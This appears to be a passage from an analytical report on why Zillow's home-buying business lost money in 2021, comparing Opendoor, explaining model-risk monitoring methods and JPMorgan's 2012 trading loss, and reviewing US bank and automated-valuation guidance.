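In its results that day, Zillow (2021) wrote down its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It also forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had signed contracts to buy but did not yet own. Because of those contracts, it went on buying homes at prices it knew were too high. An iBuyer can therefore lose money in a market turn on homes it has only promised to buy, since it can usually lower an offer when an inspector finds a fault in the house but not when its own forecast changes.

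### What the business lost

Zillow's 2021 annual report gives a pre-tax loss of $881 million for the Homes segment, which consisted almost entirely of Zillow Offers. The first-half figures below are the annual total minus the later quarters.

| 2021 | First half | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold | 4,051 | 3,032 | 8,353 | 15,436 |
| Write-downs | About $10 million | $304 million | $93 million | $408 million |
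| Pre-tax loss, Homes segment | $118 million | $422 million | $342 million | $881 million |

Write-downs made up less than half of the full-year loss. The other $474 million, about $31,000 for each home sold, went on costs such as staff, marketing, selling and holding homes, interest ($64 million) and the closure itself ($71 million, including some impairments). The segment had lost $320 million in 2020, or about $60,000 for each of the 5,337 homes it sold, though that year was unusual because Zillow stopped buying for several months during the pandemic. Even so, Zillow Offers was losing money before its valuations went wrong, and it lost money in the first half of 2021 while the homes it sold were earning good margins. It needed far more sales to cover its overheads, which helps explain why managers wanted volume so badly.

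Zillow's public estimates became more accurate in the same year. In its annual report, Zillow gave a median error of 2.65% for listed homes and 7.26% for unlisted ones, and credited the improvement to 2021 upgrades that let the model react faster to the market. Those figures measure the accuracy of estimates of a home's current sale price, so they don't show how well Zillow could predict prices six months ahead.

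### Prices that Zillow could not forecast

When Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, announced the closure, he said that home prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected and that a larger business would have made its profits and balance sheet too volatile. On the call with investors, Zillow said that it could not predict prices accurately enough to make this "a safe business to be in".

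The return on each home did swing by about 12 percentage points, from a gain of almost 6% in the second quarter to a loss of 6.2% in the fourth. Barton's concern about scale is also reasonable. If Zillow had bought 5,000 homes a month and taken four months to resell each one, it would have owned 20,000 homes at a time, worth about $7.8 billion at its average 2021 price. Overestimating them all by 7% would have cost $543 million, about as much as the $545 million its websites and advertising business earned before tax in all of 2021.

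This is the shared error described in the theory section, and the accounts fit it well. Zillow's write-downs were mainly on homes it bought in the second half of the year, after its forecasts had risen.

National house prices kept rising in the autumn of 2021, though more slowly than in the spring. Zillow therefore lost money because it had expected too much growth or had paid more than its own forecast justified. Opendoor bought about 15,000 homes in the same quarter, more than Zillow did, yet its write-downs for all of 2021 were less than a fifth of Zillow's. If the market had been impossible to forecast, Opendoor should have suffered too. The comparison is imperfect because the two companies bought in different places and Opendoor had more experience, but it suggests that a good part of the problem was particular to Zillow.

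*Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) describes a Bank of America study of more than 300 homes that Zillow had bought and put up for sale. The study found that Zillow had overpaid heavily in some cities, which left it exposed to even a mild cooling of the housing market. The sample included only homes that were still for sale, so bad purchases were probably overrepresented.

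### Project Ketchup

The shareholders blame managers, alleging that Zillow started a programme called "Project Ketchup" to catch up with its rivals. Zillow had previously based its offers on an algorithm and the work of specialist pricing analysts. Under the programme, according to the complaint, purchasing managers added overlays that raised the algorithm's price by as much as 7%. Zillow denied fraud, and no court has ruled on whether the programme worked as the shareholders describe.

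The plaintiffs' best evidence is that the alleged overlays are about the same size as the overpayment Zillow reported. According to the complaint, Zillow disclosed on 2 November that it had overpaid for its homes by 5–7% on average.

The match is suggestive but weaker than it looks. Seven per cent was the alleged maximum, so the average overlay was presumably lower. A forecast 6% too high would also have produced a 6% overpayment without any overlay. An overlay also raises the loss on each home by less than its full amount. In the theory section's example (valuation errors of 6%, a 5% discount and a 3% saving for the owner), adding 7% to every offer has these effects.

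| | No overlay | 7% overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who accept | 37% | 80% |
| Average loss per home bought | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Total loss on 1,000 offers for $400,000 homes | $1.7 million | $13.1 million |

Purchases more than double, as the shareholders say Zillow's did, and the total loss grows almost eightfold. But the loss per home rises by three points instead of seven, because the higher offers also win homes that the model had valued correctly or too low. On these assumptions, overlays could explain perhaps half of Zillow's overpayment, and the rest would most likely come from the forecast.

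There seems to be less dispute about whether Zillow used overlays than about how large they were and why managers used them. In its appeal, Zillow argued that it had not revealed its use of manual overlays until 9 and 17 November 2021, after the period the lawsuit covers. In making that argument about timing, Zillow did not deny that the overlays existed.

The evidence that Zillow cut human review as it sped up is thinner. In his summary, Judge Zilly says that analysts had helped to set the original prices and that managers later applied overlays, but he does not say that Zillow removed the analysts. The claim that the company took out most human interaction comes from the unnamed person who spoke to The Real Deal in 2021. If the complaint is right, people were closely involved in the 2021 prices and changed thousands of them by rule, all in the same direction.

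### Owners who knew more, and a backlog of repairs

Adverse selection, the explanation that Etzioni made popular, probably cost Zillow money in every quarter, but it is hard to see how it could have caused the swing. Owners could also turn down low offers and accept high ones in the spring, when Zillow was earning almost 6% on the homes it sold. In the theory section's example, the model's errors would have to double, from 6% to 12%, for selection alone to raise the loss per home from 1.1% to about 6%. Zillow's published accuracy figures show no sign of such an increase.

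The published figures don't settle the question, however, because they cover all homes that sold, not just the ones Zillow bought. If Zillow had moved into cities or types of home that its model valued badly, as Seru suggested, selection would have worsened without a change in the median error. The fast market of 2021 may also have made selection worse, as Buchak and colleagues argued.

Zillow did have a backlog of repairs. Its Homes revenue in the third quarter was $1.19 billion, compared with a forecast of $1.45 billion, and the company blamed limits on how fast it could renovate and resell homes. The shortfall amounts to about 700 homes at the average price. But Zillow bought 6,648 more homes than it sold that quarter, so its stock would still have grown by about 6,000 homes without the shortfall.

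Zillow attributed the delay to shortages of labour and materials. The shareholders allege that Zillow caused the delay itself by cutting the amount of work it gave contractors and the rates it paid, so many turned down its jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that the company had also misread the market and overpaid for homes.

Delay alone can't account for a 5–7% overpayment. On 30 September, Zillow had owned the homes it bought that quarter for three months at most. At the 0.7% a month assumed in the theory section, holding them had cost about 2%, and a rising market should have covered some of that. A backlog lengthens the period over which the company has to forecast prices, so taking seven months to resell a home instead of four adds three months of forecast error.

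Clearing the backlog also did not restore Zillow's profit. In the fourth quarter, the company completed 39% more renovations than in the third and sold 8,353 homes, but it still lost 6.2% per home before interest.

The public evidence suggests that an overly high forecast and the overlay added to it caused most of the losses, and that rapid buying multiplied them. Selection and the backlog seem to have caused smaller, steadier losses. The relative size of each cause's effect is a guess.

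### The shareholders' lawsuit

An investor sued Zillow in November 2021, two weeks after the closure. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*, the legal news service Law360's record of the case, shows that the judge refused to dismiss the suit in December 2022. In August 2024 he certified a class, allowing one shareholder, Jeremy Jaeger, to sue on behalf of everyone who had bought Zillow's shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021.

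In a shareholder suit like the one against Zillow, investors don't have to prove that each of them read the company's statements. The law presumes that the share price reflected those statements, unless the company can show that the statements had no effect on the price. Zillow argued on appeal that its early statements about better pricing models did not match its autumn admissions, because none of the autumn announcements mentioned overlays. The appeals court disagreed in September 2025. The judges found the two sets of statements close enough, since Zillow had claimed progress on its pricing models and then closed the business a few months later because it could not forecast prices.

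The ruling concerned whether the case could go ahead as a class action. It did not find that Zillow had misled anyone, or that overlays had caused the losses.

In June 2026, Zillow asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case. In July, the trial judge set a trial for September 2027. The Supreme Court denied Zillow's petition on 5 October (docket, *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger*, 2026).

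On 28 October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash to settle the shareholders' class action, according to Stempel (2026), in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*. Zillow admitted no wrongdoing, and insurance will cover about $48 million. The settlement still requires a judge's approval, but there will probably be no trial. The shareholders' lawyers, Hagens Berman (2026), call it potentially the largest securities settlement in the history of that federal district.

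The settlement payment is about half of the 2021 write-downs. A company that uses a model to buy assets can therefore lose money twice from the model's errors, first when it resells the assets and again if investors say it misdescribed the model to them. The settlement also makes it harder to work out what went wrong, because a trial would probably have made more of Zillow's pricing records public.

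### Selling the remaining homes

Zillow's first results after the closure, reported in its letter to shareholders for the last three months of 2021, were better than it had forecast (Zillow, 2022).

| Fourth quarter of 2021 | Forecast in November | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Homes sold | About 5,000 | 8,353 |
| Write-downs | $240–265 million | $93 million |
| Loss before interest, tax and certain other items, Homes segment | $330–365 million | $206 million |

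Zillow's inventory stayed at about 10,000 homes, so its purchases under contracts it had already signed must have roughly matched its sales. If the whole write-down forecast was for those purchases, Zillow expected in November to lose about $30,000 on each home but then wrote off only about $11,000. The $19,000 difference is nearly 5% of the price of a home.

Zillow's forecasts were too low in the spring, too high in the summer and too low again in November. The November error supports Barton's claim that the company could not forecast prices well, because by then managers had no reason to raise prices to win more homes. But Zillow had just announced the closure, which gave it a reason to be pessimistic, since larger write-downs make later results look better.

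Zillow reported a gross profit of $1,714 on each home sold in the fourth quarter, but also an average loss of $24,738 a home before interest. Both figures are correct because they measure cost differently. Once a company writes a home down, the lower value becomes its cost in the accounts, so the sale can show a gross profit even if the home sells for less than the company paid. The $24,738 loss is based on what Zillow originally paid and includes the costs of holding and selling the home.

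Zillow was not a distressed seller. It had $3.1 billion of cash and investments at the end of the year and had met the terms of its loans. The first of its three home-buying credit lines, with $770 million outstanding, was not due until May 2022. In December it spent $302 million buying back its own shares. It could sell homes in bulk or one at a time, and it did both. The Real Deal (2022) reported that one large landlord had bought 2,000 of the homes in November.

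By February 2022, Zillow had buyers or agreed terms for more than 85% of the homes it expected to resell. It forecast a much smaller Homes loss for the first quarter, about $37.5 million on revenue of $2.75 billion. It also expected the closure as a whole to bring in cash, though this did not imply a profit. Zillow had already paid for the homes, so selling them brought in cash even at a loss.

In the theory section's hold-or-sell example, waiting beat a bulk sale unless prices fell by more than about 0.3% a month. Prices were rising in the winter of 2021–22, so Zillow should have gained from every month it waited for an ordinary buyer. The results can't confirm this directly, because Zillow did not publish separate prices for bulk and ordinary sales. They do show that write-downs are forecasts too, since an investor who took the $240–265 million as the known cost of getting out would have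 been wrong by about $160 million within three months.

Selling quickly also protected Zillow from the sharpest rise in mortgage rates in decades, which it would have faced if it had responded to the good winter results by keeping its homes for another year.

### Opendoor in 2022 and after

Opendoor kept buying homes into the spring of 2022. The typical rate on a 30-year US mortgage rose from about 3% at the start of the year to about 7% in the autumn, which sharply reduced what buyers could afford. In mid-2022, Opendoor owned about 17,000 homes worth more than $6 billion. In the third quarter it wrote them down by $573 million, roughly 9% of their value. Its write-downs for the year were $737 million, and its net loss was about $1.4 billion.

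| | Homes sold | Revenue from homes | Write-downs | Write-downs as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow Offers, 2021 | 15,436 | $6.0 billion | $408 million | 6.8% |
| Opendoor, 2022 | 39,183 | $15.6 billion | $737 million | 4.7% |
| Opendoor, 2025 | 11,791 | $4.4 billion | $57 million | 1.3% |

Opendoor lost more money, but Zillow lost more per dollar of homes sold, and in a market that was still rising. This is further evidence that something besides the market went wrong at Zillow. The ratio is rough because it makes losses look smaller at a company that sold many homes early in the year, before its valuations went wrong, as Opendoor did.

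In 2022 Opendoor's pricing errors were shared across many homes because higher mortgage rates lowered prices in most of its cities at once. A more accurate estimate of each home's value in May would have made little difference by October.

Part of Opendoor's 2022 loss appears a year late in some of its figures. Its contribution profit, which compares each resale with the original purchase price, was minus 3.7% of revenue in 2023. It had bought many of the homes it sold that year at 2022 prices and had already written them down. The contribution figure alone would therefore make Opendoor's 2023 pricing look bad, although it made the bad purchases in 2022.

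Opendoor became much more careful, cutting its purchases from about 35,000 homes in 2022 to about 11,000 in 2023 and lowering its offers relative to its estimates. Contribution profit recovered in 2024, but the company still made a net loss of almost $400 million that year because it sold too few homes to cover its staff, technology and other overheads. The table of discounts in the theory section shows the same problem.

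Opendoor's caution didn't keep it from buying hard-to-sell homes. By the third quarter of 2025, about half of its listings had been on the market for more than 120 days. Adverse selection may be partly to blame, since an owner who accepts a very low offer may know that the home will be hard to sell. The share of old listings also rises when a company buys fewer homes, because it adds fewer new listings.

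### Opendoor's return to fast buying

In late 2025, under a new chief executive, Kaz Nejatian, Opendoor set out to buy many more homes, earn less on each and resell them faster. By the third quarter of 2026, it was buying roughly four times as many homes as a year earlier.

Cutting the discount has much the same effect on offers as adding an overlay. In the theory section's example with errors of 3%, a cut from 5% to 3% doubles purchases and halves the profit on each home. Total profit stays the same, but a shared error costs twice as much. The strategy pays only if the extra volume brings another benefit, such as lower overheads per home, or if the company resells so fast that it holds few homes when the market turns.

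Resale speed is therefore the main figure to track. Opendoor reports the share of its listed homes that have been on the market for more than 120 days.

| Quarter | Share of listed homes on the market for more than 120 days |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 51% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 33% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 10% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 9% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 18% |

Fast buying by itself lowers the share of homes listed for more than 120 days, which fell from 51% to 9%. Suppose a company has 1,000 homes listed, 300 of them for more than 120 days. If it lists another 1,000, the share drops from 30% to 15% even if none of the older listings have sold. The new homes can't pass 120 days for about four months, so until then the share is little guide to how well they are selling.

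The rise to 18% in the third quarter of 2026 came while the company was still adding new homes quickly. It may reflect the first large groups of purchases reaching 120 days, or the slower sales that usually follow the summer. Although 18% is still far below the level of a year earlier, the doubling probably understates how much sales of the older homes had slowed, because the total included so many new listings.

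In that quarter Opendoor bought 4,865 homes and sold 2,728. It ended the quarter with $2.57 billion of homes and wrote off $53 million, nearly as much as in all of 2025. At its average 2025 price, the extra 2,137 homes added about $800 million to its holdings. If the homes it sold earned the second quarter's 5.8% margin, they brought in about $59 million, and the write-offs equaled about 90% of that.

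Some write-downs are normal for a growing company, because accounting rules make it record a loss as soon as it expects one but a gain only when it sells. If Opendoor buys two homes for $370,000 each, and one turns out to be worth $20,000 more and the other $20,000 less, it writes down $20,000 now and reports the gain months later. Write-downs will therefore grow with the stock of homes even when the errors cancel out. Opendoor's write-downs are about 2% of its holdings, well below its 9% in late 2022 and Zillow's nearly 8% of the average sale price, or roughly $30,000 a home, in the third quarter of 2021.

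Still, like Zillow in 2021, Opendoor cut its margin for error in order to grow and bought far more homes than it sold. Zillow bought 3.2 homes for every one it sold in its last quarter of expansion, and Opendoor bought 1.8 in the third quarter of 2026. If Opendoor's estimates were 5–7% too high across its holdings, as Zillow's purchase prices allegedly were, it would lose between about $130 million and $180 million. A repeat of late 2022 would cost it about $230 million. Opendoor's contribution profit for all of 2025 was $150 million. Losses of that size would not necessarily put it out of business, since it survived much larger ones in 2022 and its lenders can generally claim only the homes.

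### How far two cases go

In 2021, Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars on homes even though its home estimates, judged by the usual median error, were good and improving. Using a model in a difficult market doesn't always lead to such losses. Opendoor bought more homes than Zillow in the summer of 2021 and had only small write-downs that year, but it had large ones in 2022, when the shock was bigger.

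These two histories can't show how often accurate models lead to large losses. People study Zillow Offers because it failed on a large scale, and a company that made the same mistakes in a year when prices kept accelerating would have looked well run. A firm's survival also doesn't measure how well it priced homes. Zillow, which had a profitable business to protect, closed Zillow Offers after write-downs of $408 million, while Opendoor, which had no other business to fall back on, kept operating after write-downs of $737 million.

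The companies have not published enough data to divide the blame exactly. Neither has released the errors of the model it used to price its purchases, which are different from the errors of its public estimates and the results of its sales. Neither has published the overlays it applied to each home or the offers that owners refused. Without these data, several combinations of causes could explain the same 6% loss on each home.

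| Cause of the loss | Mostly forecast | Mostly overlay | Mostly selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of future prices too high | 5 points | 1 point | 0 points |
| Overlay added by managers | 0 points | 4 points | 1 point |
| Owners accepting offers that were too high | 1 point | 1 point | 5 points |
| Loss per home | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The figures are invented, and the three causes would overlap in practice. Zillow's swing from profit to loss makes the last column the least likely explanation, and Opendoor's better results in the same quarter are evidence against the first. But outsiders can't tell from the accounts how much of the loss each cause produced, and the volume of purchases multiplies the loss from all three. The remedies also differ, since the first company needs to hold fewer homes or sell them faster, the second needs to control its managers, and the third needs to inspect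 homes more carefully before it bids.

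## How firms monitor model risk, and how late the warning comes

Zillow and Opendoor could test for bad forecasts, overlays and adverse selection themselves, because they hold records that outsiders can't see. Bank supervisors call this work model risk management, where model risk is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. In April 2026, the three main US bank regulators issued new guidance on it, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The practices below follow that guidance where it covers them, and common industry practice elsewhere.

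### What a firm checks

A firm first needs an inventory of its models that lists the purpose, data, owner and known weaknesses of each. The regulators also advise banks to look at models together, because several may rely on the same assumption or data. An iBuyer might use one model to set offers, another to set asking prices and a third to forecast profit. If all three use the same price forecast, an error in that forecast will affect them all at once. The inventory should list overlays too, since a rule that adds 7% to every offer matters more than most changes to a model.

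People who did not build the model should test it, both before its first use and afterwards. The regulators call this "effective challenge" and say it takes expertise, independence and enough standing in the firm to force a change. Standing is probably the hardest to arrange, because a validator who reports to the head of purchasing will find it difficult to say that the company is buying too many homes.

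The main test is a back-test, but the average error over all homes can hide a serious fault. Suppose a company resells 3,000 homes worth $370,000 each. The model was right on average for 2,700 of them but overvalued the 300 oldest by 12%. The average error is only 1.2%, but overvaluing the old homes cost the company $13.3 million. Sorting the results by age, price and district would expose the problem, but it would also produce false alarms. If errors on single homes have a standard deviation of 10%, the average for a group of 25 homes will be off by more than 4 points about one time in twenty, so a company that checks 100 such groups should expect about five alarms from chance alone.

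An iBuyer should back-test its model on two sets of homes. Sales by other owners quickly provide a large sample and show whether the model is accurate in general. The company's own resales come later, but they reflect owners' choices about which offers to accept. If the model is accurate on the first set and 4% too high on the second, adverse selection is the most likely reason.

Other checks don't need a sale price at all. The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a model's inputs have moved from the data it learned from. The analyst sorts homes into bands, and for each band compares the share now, a, with the share in the training data, e:

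PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

| Year built | Share in training data | Share this month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2000 | 50% | 35% | 0.053 |
| 1970–2000 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Before 1970 | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.137 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little has changed, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and anything higher is a major shift. Here the company is valuing many more old homes than before, which are among the hardest to price. The index is unreliable for small groups. With three bands and only 20 homes, chance alone produces a PSI of about 0.1.

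The PSI would probably detect the change described earlier, in which a data supplier starts counting finished basements as floor area. If prices fell, however, the homes would look the same as last month, so the index would stay near zero while every estimate became too high.

A company can check its model against a rival, often called a challenger, by running both on the same homes and investigating where they disagree. But a second model trained on the same past sales will tend to miss the same turn in the market, so the comparison is more useful if the rival uses different information. For example, the company could pay appraisers to value 100 randomly chosen homes a month. If both the model and the appraisers have errors of 6%, and the errors are unrelated, the average gap between them is uncertain by about 0.85 percentage points. If the model overvalued homes by 3% on average, the company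 could detect it within a month, unless the appraisers were making the same mistake.

### Why resale results come late

Suppose an iBuyer has long bought and resold 3,000 homes a month, and on the first day of a month its model starts overvaluing homes by 6% more than usual. Buchak and colleagues found that iBuyers resell about half of their homes within three months and three quarters within six. After four months, every home from the first month was bought at least three months ago, and about half of them have been resold. By then, the company has bought 12,000 homes using the faulty model.

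The monthly accounts understate the problem, because most early resales are homes the company bought before the fault. In the table, each unsold home has the same chance of selling in any month, about 21%, an assumption that fits the figures from Buchak and colleagues.

| Months since the fault | Homes bought since then | Of these, resold | Their share of the month's resales | Fall in the month's average margin |
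|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 320 | 11% | 0.6 points |
| 2 | 6,000 | 1,200 | 29% | 1.7 points |
| 3 | 9,000 | 2,510 | 44% | 2.6 points |
| 4 | 12,000 | 4,170 | 55% | 3.3 points |

After two months, the average margin has fallen by less than two points, which a manager could easily attribute to the season. The real warning probably comes even later, because repairs keep many homes off the market in the first month.

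Grouping resales by the month of purchase removes this dilution, but early resales still understate how much the company overvalued its homes. The company sets its asking prices with the same model, so the homes it overvalued most are also the most overpriced and take the longest to sell. Suppose that half of the first month's homes are overvalued by 2% and half by 10%, and that after three months 70% of the first group and 30% of the second have sold.

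| Homes from the first month | Resold | Still unsold |
|---|---|---|
| Overvalued by 2% | 1,050 | 450 |
| Overvalued by 10% | 450 | 1,050 |
| Average overvaluation | 4.4% | 7.6% |

The error estimated from resales is 4.4%, but the true error is 6%. A manager who trusted that estimate would expect to lose about $195 million from the error across 12,000 homes at $370,000 each. The actual loss would be about $266 million, and each further month of buying would add $67 million.

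### Faster signals

Owners' replies to offers give the earliest evidence of model error. In the theory section's example, 37% of owners accept, so the company must make about 8,100 offers a month, or 270 a day, to buy 3,000 homes. If the model starts overvaluing every home by 3%, acceptance rises to 57%. Chance moves the rate on a single day's offers by only about 3 points, so the jump would be obvious within days of owners replying.

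A rise in the share of owners who accept offers looks like success, and Zillow treated its surge in purchases in 2021 that way. The acceptance rate also reflects only what owners know, so it won't move if neither they nor the company foresees a fall in prices.

The next evidence comes after the company lists the homes. Few viewings and early price cuts show that buyers think the asking price is too high, and these signs cover the unsold homes that the resale figures leave out. Time on the market is a slower signal, and Opendoor's 120-day measure can't reflect a bad month of purchases until at least four months after the homes are listed.

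A lender can watch for borrowers who miss one of their first few payments. Suppose it makes 1,000 loans a month and 2% of borrowers usually miss an early payment. If the rate rises to 3%, the lender sees 30 of these borrowers a month instead of 20. One such month could be chance, but three in a row would be hard to attribute to chance. This is much faster than waiting two years for defaults, as the car lender in the study by Jansen and colleagues would have had to. But early missed payments mostly reveal fraud and loans that the borrower could never afford. They give little warning of a recession that starts a year later.

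| Signal | Soonest it is useful | Harmless reasons for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of offers accepted | Days | A rival has left the market, or more owners are in a hurry |
| Price cuts on listed homes | One to two months | Slower season |
| Days on the market | Two to five months | Slower season, or more unusual homes |
| Missed early payments | One to three months | Problems with billing |
| Resale margins | Four months or more | General change in prices |
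| Loan defaults | One to three years | Recession |

### Limits and a rule for stopping

Even the fast signals are ambiguous, so a company also needs a limit on how much it can lose before it understands them. Suppose it has $400 million of capital and is willing to lose half of it to a 9% error shared across its homes, roughly the size of Opendoor's write-down in late 2022. It can then hold $200 million / 0.09, or about $2.2 billion of homes. That limit is 6,000 homes, including any it has contracted to buy.

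At the resale speed above, a company that buys 3,000 homes a month ends up holding about 13,000, so this limit allows only about 1,400 purchases a month. If homes start taking 50% longer to sell, buying 1,400 a month leads to a stock of about 9,000, and the company has to cut its purchases by a third to stay within the limit. A limit on monthly purchases would not require that cut.

The rule for when to stop buying is harder to set, because stopping gives up profit. At its 2025 margin, Opendoor earns $12,700 on an average home before interest and most overheads. If the model overvalues the home by an extra 6%, the company pays $22,200 too much and loses $9,500. It should keep buying as long as the chance of that overvaluation is below 12,700 / 22,200, or 57%. If the suspected overvaluation is 10%, the threshold is 34%.

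These thresholds are higher than one might expect, which may partly explain why sensible managers stop late. They are too high for a company with a lot of debt, which a large loss could put out of business. They also allow only for continuing or stopping, but a company that halves its purchases when acceptance jumps will halve its exposure and still get new evidence. Whatever the rule, managers need to write it down before trouble starts and give control of it to someone without a purchase target.

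### JPMorgan's trading loss

JPMorgan had most of these checks in 2012 and still lost at least $6.2 billion on one large portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. The portfolio belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits. The bank's own *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* and *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, both gave detailed accounts in 2013.

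According to the Senate report, the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012, measured by the net face value of the contracts. In January it pushed the bank over its limit for value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. The bank temporarily raised the limit, and at the end of the month it approved a new VaR model for the office. The office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the position had not become any safer.

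The bank's task force found that the new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, with staff copying data from one to the next by hand. One formula, meant to measure how much a rate had changed, divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10 / 210, or 4.8%, instead of 10 / 105, or 9.5%. This mistake probably halved the measured volatility of the rates it affected. The task force could not determine how much of the fall in VaR came from the mistake, since other features of the new model also changed the figure.

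The bank's independent model review group asked for only limited back-testing of this model and did not analyse the results closely enough, according to the task force. The task force also found that the model's developer had never built a VaR model before.

Other warnings did reach the office. The Senate report counts more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels between January and April. A separate risk model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which was close to the eventual loss, though partly by luck. One of the office's risk managers dismissed the figure as "garbage". The breaches led to arguments about the measures and to higher limits, but not to a smaller position.

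On 23 March the head of the office told the traders to stop trading. By the end of the month the office had reported losses of about $720 million, and the bank later added $660 million because the traders had valued their positions too favourably. More than three quarters of the final loss came after trading had stopped. The position was so large compared with its market that the bank could not sell it quickly without pushing prices further against itself. Zillow faced a similar problem on a smaller scale when it had to complete purchases it had already agreed to.

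JPMorgan's case is weak evidence about houses, because derivatives have daily prices and traders can hide losses in ways that an iBuyer can't. It is more useful as evidence of how people respond to warnings. The false value-at-risk figure delayed one warning, but the bank had others, and by early March it had enough information to act on them.

### The US guidance for banks

When JPMorgan approved the new model, US guidance on model risk was nine months old. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had issued it in April 2011 as SR 11-7, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with new guidance, which is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. Two law firm publications, Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies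 Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), compare the old and new versions closely.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Almost any quantitative method that turns data into estimates | Only complex methods, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No set interval |
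| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines and pay | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Early warning measures, override analysis, comparison with other models | Detailed discussion | Little or none |
| Size of bank | No threshold, until the FDIC set one of $1 billion | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion of assets |
| Status | Not binding, but linked to what supervisors expected | Explicitly not enforceable |

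Under the agencies' guidance, banks should still examine a model's design, compare its results with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it. The agencies also mention overlays as one response when a model deteriorates. But they removed much of the detail on measuring overrides and on the checks that would give the earliest warning. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

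The narrower definition may leave a gap. A standing rule that adds 7% to every offer is simple arithmetic, so a bank could argue that the guidance doesn't cover it if nobody adopted it to correct a model. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count as a model, even though it used spreadsheets, because it applied statistical theory.

The agencies will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the text, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. This may be a bigger change than it sounds, because examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as though it had the force of law, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

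Banks' trade groups wanted the change. Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, called the update practical and said the old text had created uncertainty that held back innovation, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026). The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, had called for the repeal of SR 11-7. Senior model risk executives at US banks, who used the guidance, disagreed and wanted consistent supervision and audit of models, as *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* reports. Their jobs depend partly on such rules, but they also see more of the models than anyone else.

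The new guidance covers ordinary machine-learning models, such as the boosted trees used for valuation. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The guidance would therefore cover a bank's price model but not a language model that reads property descriptions to supply that model's inputs.

The most forceful criticism concerns this exclusion. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that the old framework suited language models badly but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. When several agents work in a chain, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. The article cites a 2026 Deloitte Global report in which nearly three quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but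 only 21% had a mature way of governing them. Those figures concern agents and governance in general, so they don't show how many lenders or home buyers back-test their models or track drift.

In November, the OCC filled part of the gap for its own examiners with a framework on banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI (OCC, 2026). The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out, and it sets no requirements for banks. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, which is close to the distinction between median error and tail error.

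None of this applies directly to Zillow or Opendoor, which are not banks. A bank that lends to an iBuyer has its own reasons to ask how the company values the homes that secure the loan, but their contract governs that.

### The US rule on automated valuations

A separate rule on AVMs is binding. Congress required it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and six agencies adopted it in 2024. Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025) confirms that it took effect on 1 October 2025. It applies to mortgage lenders, and to companies that turn mortgages into securities, when they use an AVM to value a borrower's main home. They must have policies and controls designed to do five things:

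1. give the lender good reason to trust the estimates;
2. stop anyone from tampering with the data;
3. try to keep out people with a stake in the result;
4. test and review valuations picked at random;
5. obey the laws against discrimination.

The rule sets no maximum error, minimum hit rate or testing schedule. The agencies, including the FHFA, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, chose this flexibility so that each firm could fit its controls to its size and risks. Most of the roughly 50 commenters on the proposal supported that. Some wanted the rule to cover the companies that build AVMs, because lenders have no control over how the models work. The agencies replied that the law applies to lenders and issuers, who can get help from their suppliers.

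Random testing is probably the most useful of the five for preventing losses, because it checks estimates that nobody had a reason to question. It is easier for a home purchase, where the lender can compare the estimate with the sale price, than for a refinancing, where the lender may need an appraisal.

The rule also leaves out the use of AVMs to monitor existing loans. A lender must control the quality of a valuation when it makes the loan, but not when it uses the same software two years later to see how far its collateral has fallen in value. That later valuation is the one that would reveal a shared error. The agencies reasoned that the lender has already made its credit decision by then, and that a wider rule would cost more. The rule doesn't cover an iBuyer's purchases either, since buying a home is not a credit decision.

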